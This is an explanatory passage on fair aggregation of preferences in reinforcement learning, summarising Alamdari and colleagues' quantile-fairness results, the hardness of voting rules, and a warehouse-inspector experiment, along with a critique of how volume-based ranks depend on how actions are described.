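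A policy is *q*-quantile fair if everyone ranks it at *q* or higher. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a 1/*e*-quantile fair policy (1/*e* is about 0.368) always exists, however many people there are. Their proof uses the policy at the polytope's centre of mass. Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through the centre of mass of a convex body leaves at least 1/*e* of the volume on each side. The policy at the centre therefore does at least as well as that share of policies under every possible reward function.

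No higher guarantee is possible for every problem. Suppose there is one state with ℓ actions and ℓ people, each of whom is harmed by a different action and indifferent among the others. Under any policy, someone suffers their harmful action at least 1/ℓ of the time. The share of policies that are at least as bad for that person is at most

$$\left(\frac{\ell-1}{\ell}\right)^{\ell-1}$$

which is 0.44 for three people and approaches 1/*e* as ℓ grows. In the example that Alamdari and colleagues print, each person instead has one favourite action. That version doesn't prove the point, because dividing the time equally would give everyone a rank of at least 0.5.

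The policy at the centre does not depend on anyone's preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues also look for the policy with the highest *q*, which they call max-quantile. For any given *q*, a program can calculate the return each person needs and efficiently check whether some policy gives everyone the return they need. It then raises or lowers *q* to get as close as desired to the best value. Estimating the volumes is the slow part, but efficient approximate methods exist.

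Some voting rules are much harder to apply. Plurality selects the policy that is optimal for the most people. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding this policy is NP-hard and that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a policy that is optimal for much more than a fraction $1/\sqrt n$ of the largest possible number of people. In the problems used for their proof, each state is a conflict between two people, and each of the two actions gives one of them what they want. Finding the plurality policy then means finding the largest group of people with no conflicts among them, which was already known to be hard.

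Under approval voting, a person approves any policy with a rank of at least α. When α is at most 1/*e*, the fairness guarantee ensures that at least one policy has everyone's approval. When α is above 7/8, finding the policy with the most approvals is NP-hard. Maximising the Borda count, which adds up the ranks, is also suspected to be hard, but this remains an open question. A *q*-quantile fair policy always achieves at least a fraction *q* of the highest Borda count.

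### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated inspector who can monitor at most one of five warehouses at a time. An unmonitored warehouse can become risky and then have an incident, while monitoring returns it to normal. Each agent cares about certain warehouses and loses 100 to 250 points per step for an incident in one of them. The researchers multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor, between 0.25 and 5 when there were five agents and up to 10 when there were ten. Each agent also loses one point whenever the inspector monitors a warehouse.

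In one version, each of five agents cared about a different warehouse, and in the other, ten agents cared about random sets of warehouses. The utilitarian rule maximised the sum of returns, and the egalitarian rule maximised the lowest return, then the next lowest, and so on. The table gives averages over ten random cases. A lower Gini index means more equal returns.

| Rule | Gini, five agents | Nash welfare, five agents | Gini, ten agents | Nash welfare, ten agents |
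|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

With five agents, the utilitarian policy almost ignored one of them. Max-quantile gave the most equal returns in both versions, but with ten agents its Nash welfare was slightly lower than the Borda count's.

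Alamdari and colleagues calculated both measures from range-normalized returns, but their utilitarian rule added the original returns. They did not test a rule that adds range-normalized returns, which would also have removed the random factors. The experiment therefore shows how much damage mismatched units can do, but not that ranking policies by volume is better than adding normalized rewards.

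Whether the utilitarian policy was unfair also depends on what the factors represent. As with the delivery robots' lateness penalties, a larger factor may reflect greater harm or only a smaller unit of measurement. If it reflects greater harm, the utilitarian policy should give that agent's warehouses priority, but max-quantile ignores the factor either way.

Volume also depends on how the designer describes the environment. Suppose a guard can watch warehouse A or warehouse B, and each belongs to a different owner. A policy is then just the share of time *p* that the guard spends at A, and max-quantile splits the time equally. Now suppose the designer lists watching B from the front and watching it from the back as separate actions, although they protect it equally well. The polytope changes from a line segment to a triangle, and the two owners' ranks for a given *p* become

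$$1-(1-p)^2\qquad\text{and}\qquad(1-p)^2$$

They are equal when *p* is about 0.29, so the owner of A gets 29% of the guard's time instead of 50%. Listing B's action twice adds volume to the part of the polytope where the guard is mostly at B, so the owner of A needs less of the guard's time to be better off than under half of all policies.

When the guard has many actions, a policy can rank high for an owner while rarely protecting them. If the guard has 101 actions and only one protects a particular owner, a policy that takes that action 5% of the time ranks above 99.4% of all policies for that owner. A policy can reach a rank of 1/*e*, above about 37% of policies, by taking that action less than 0.5% of the time.
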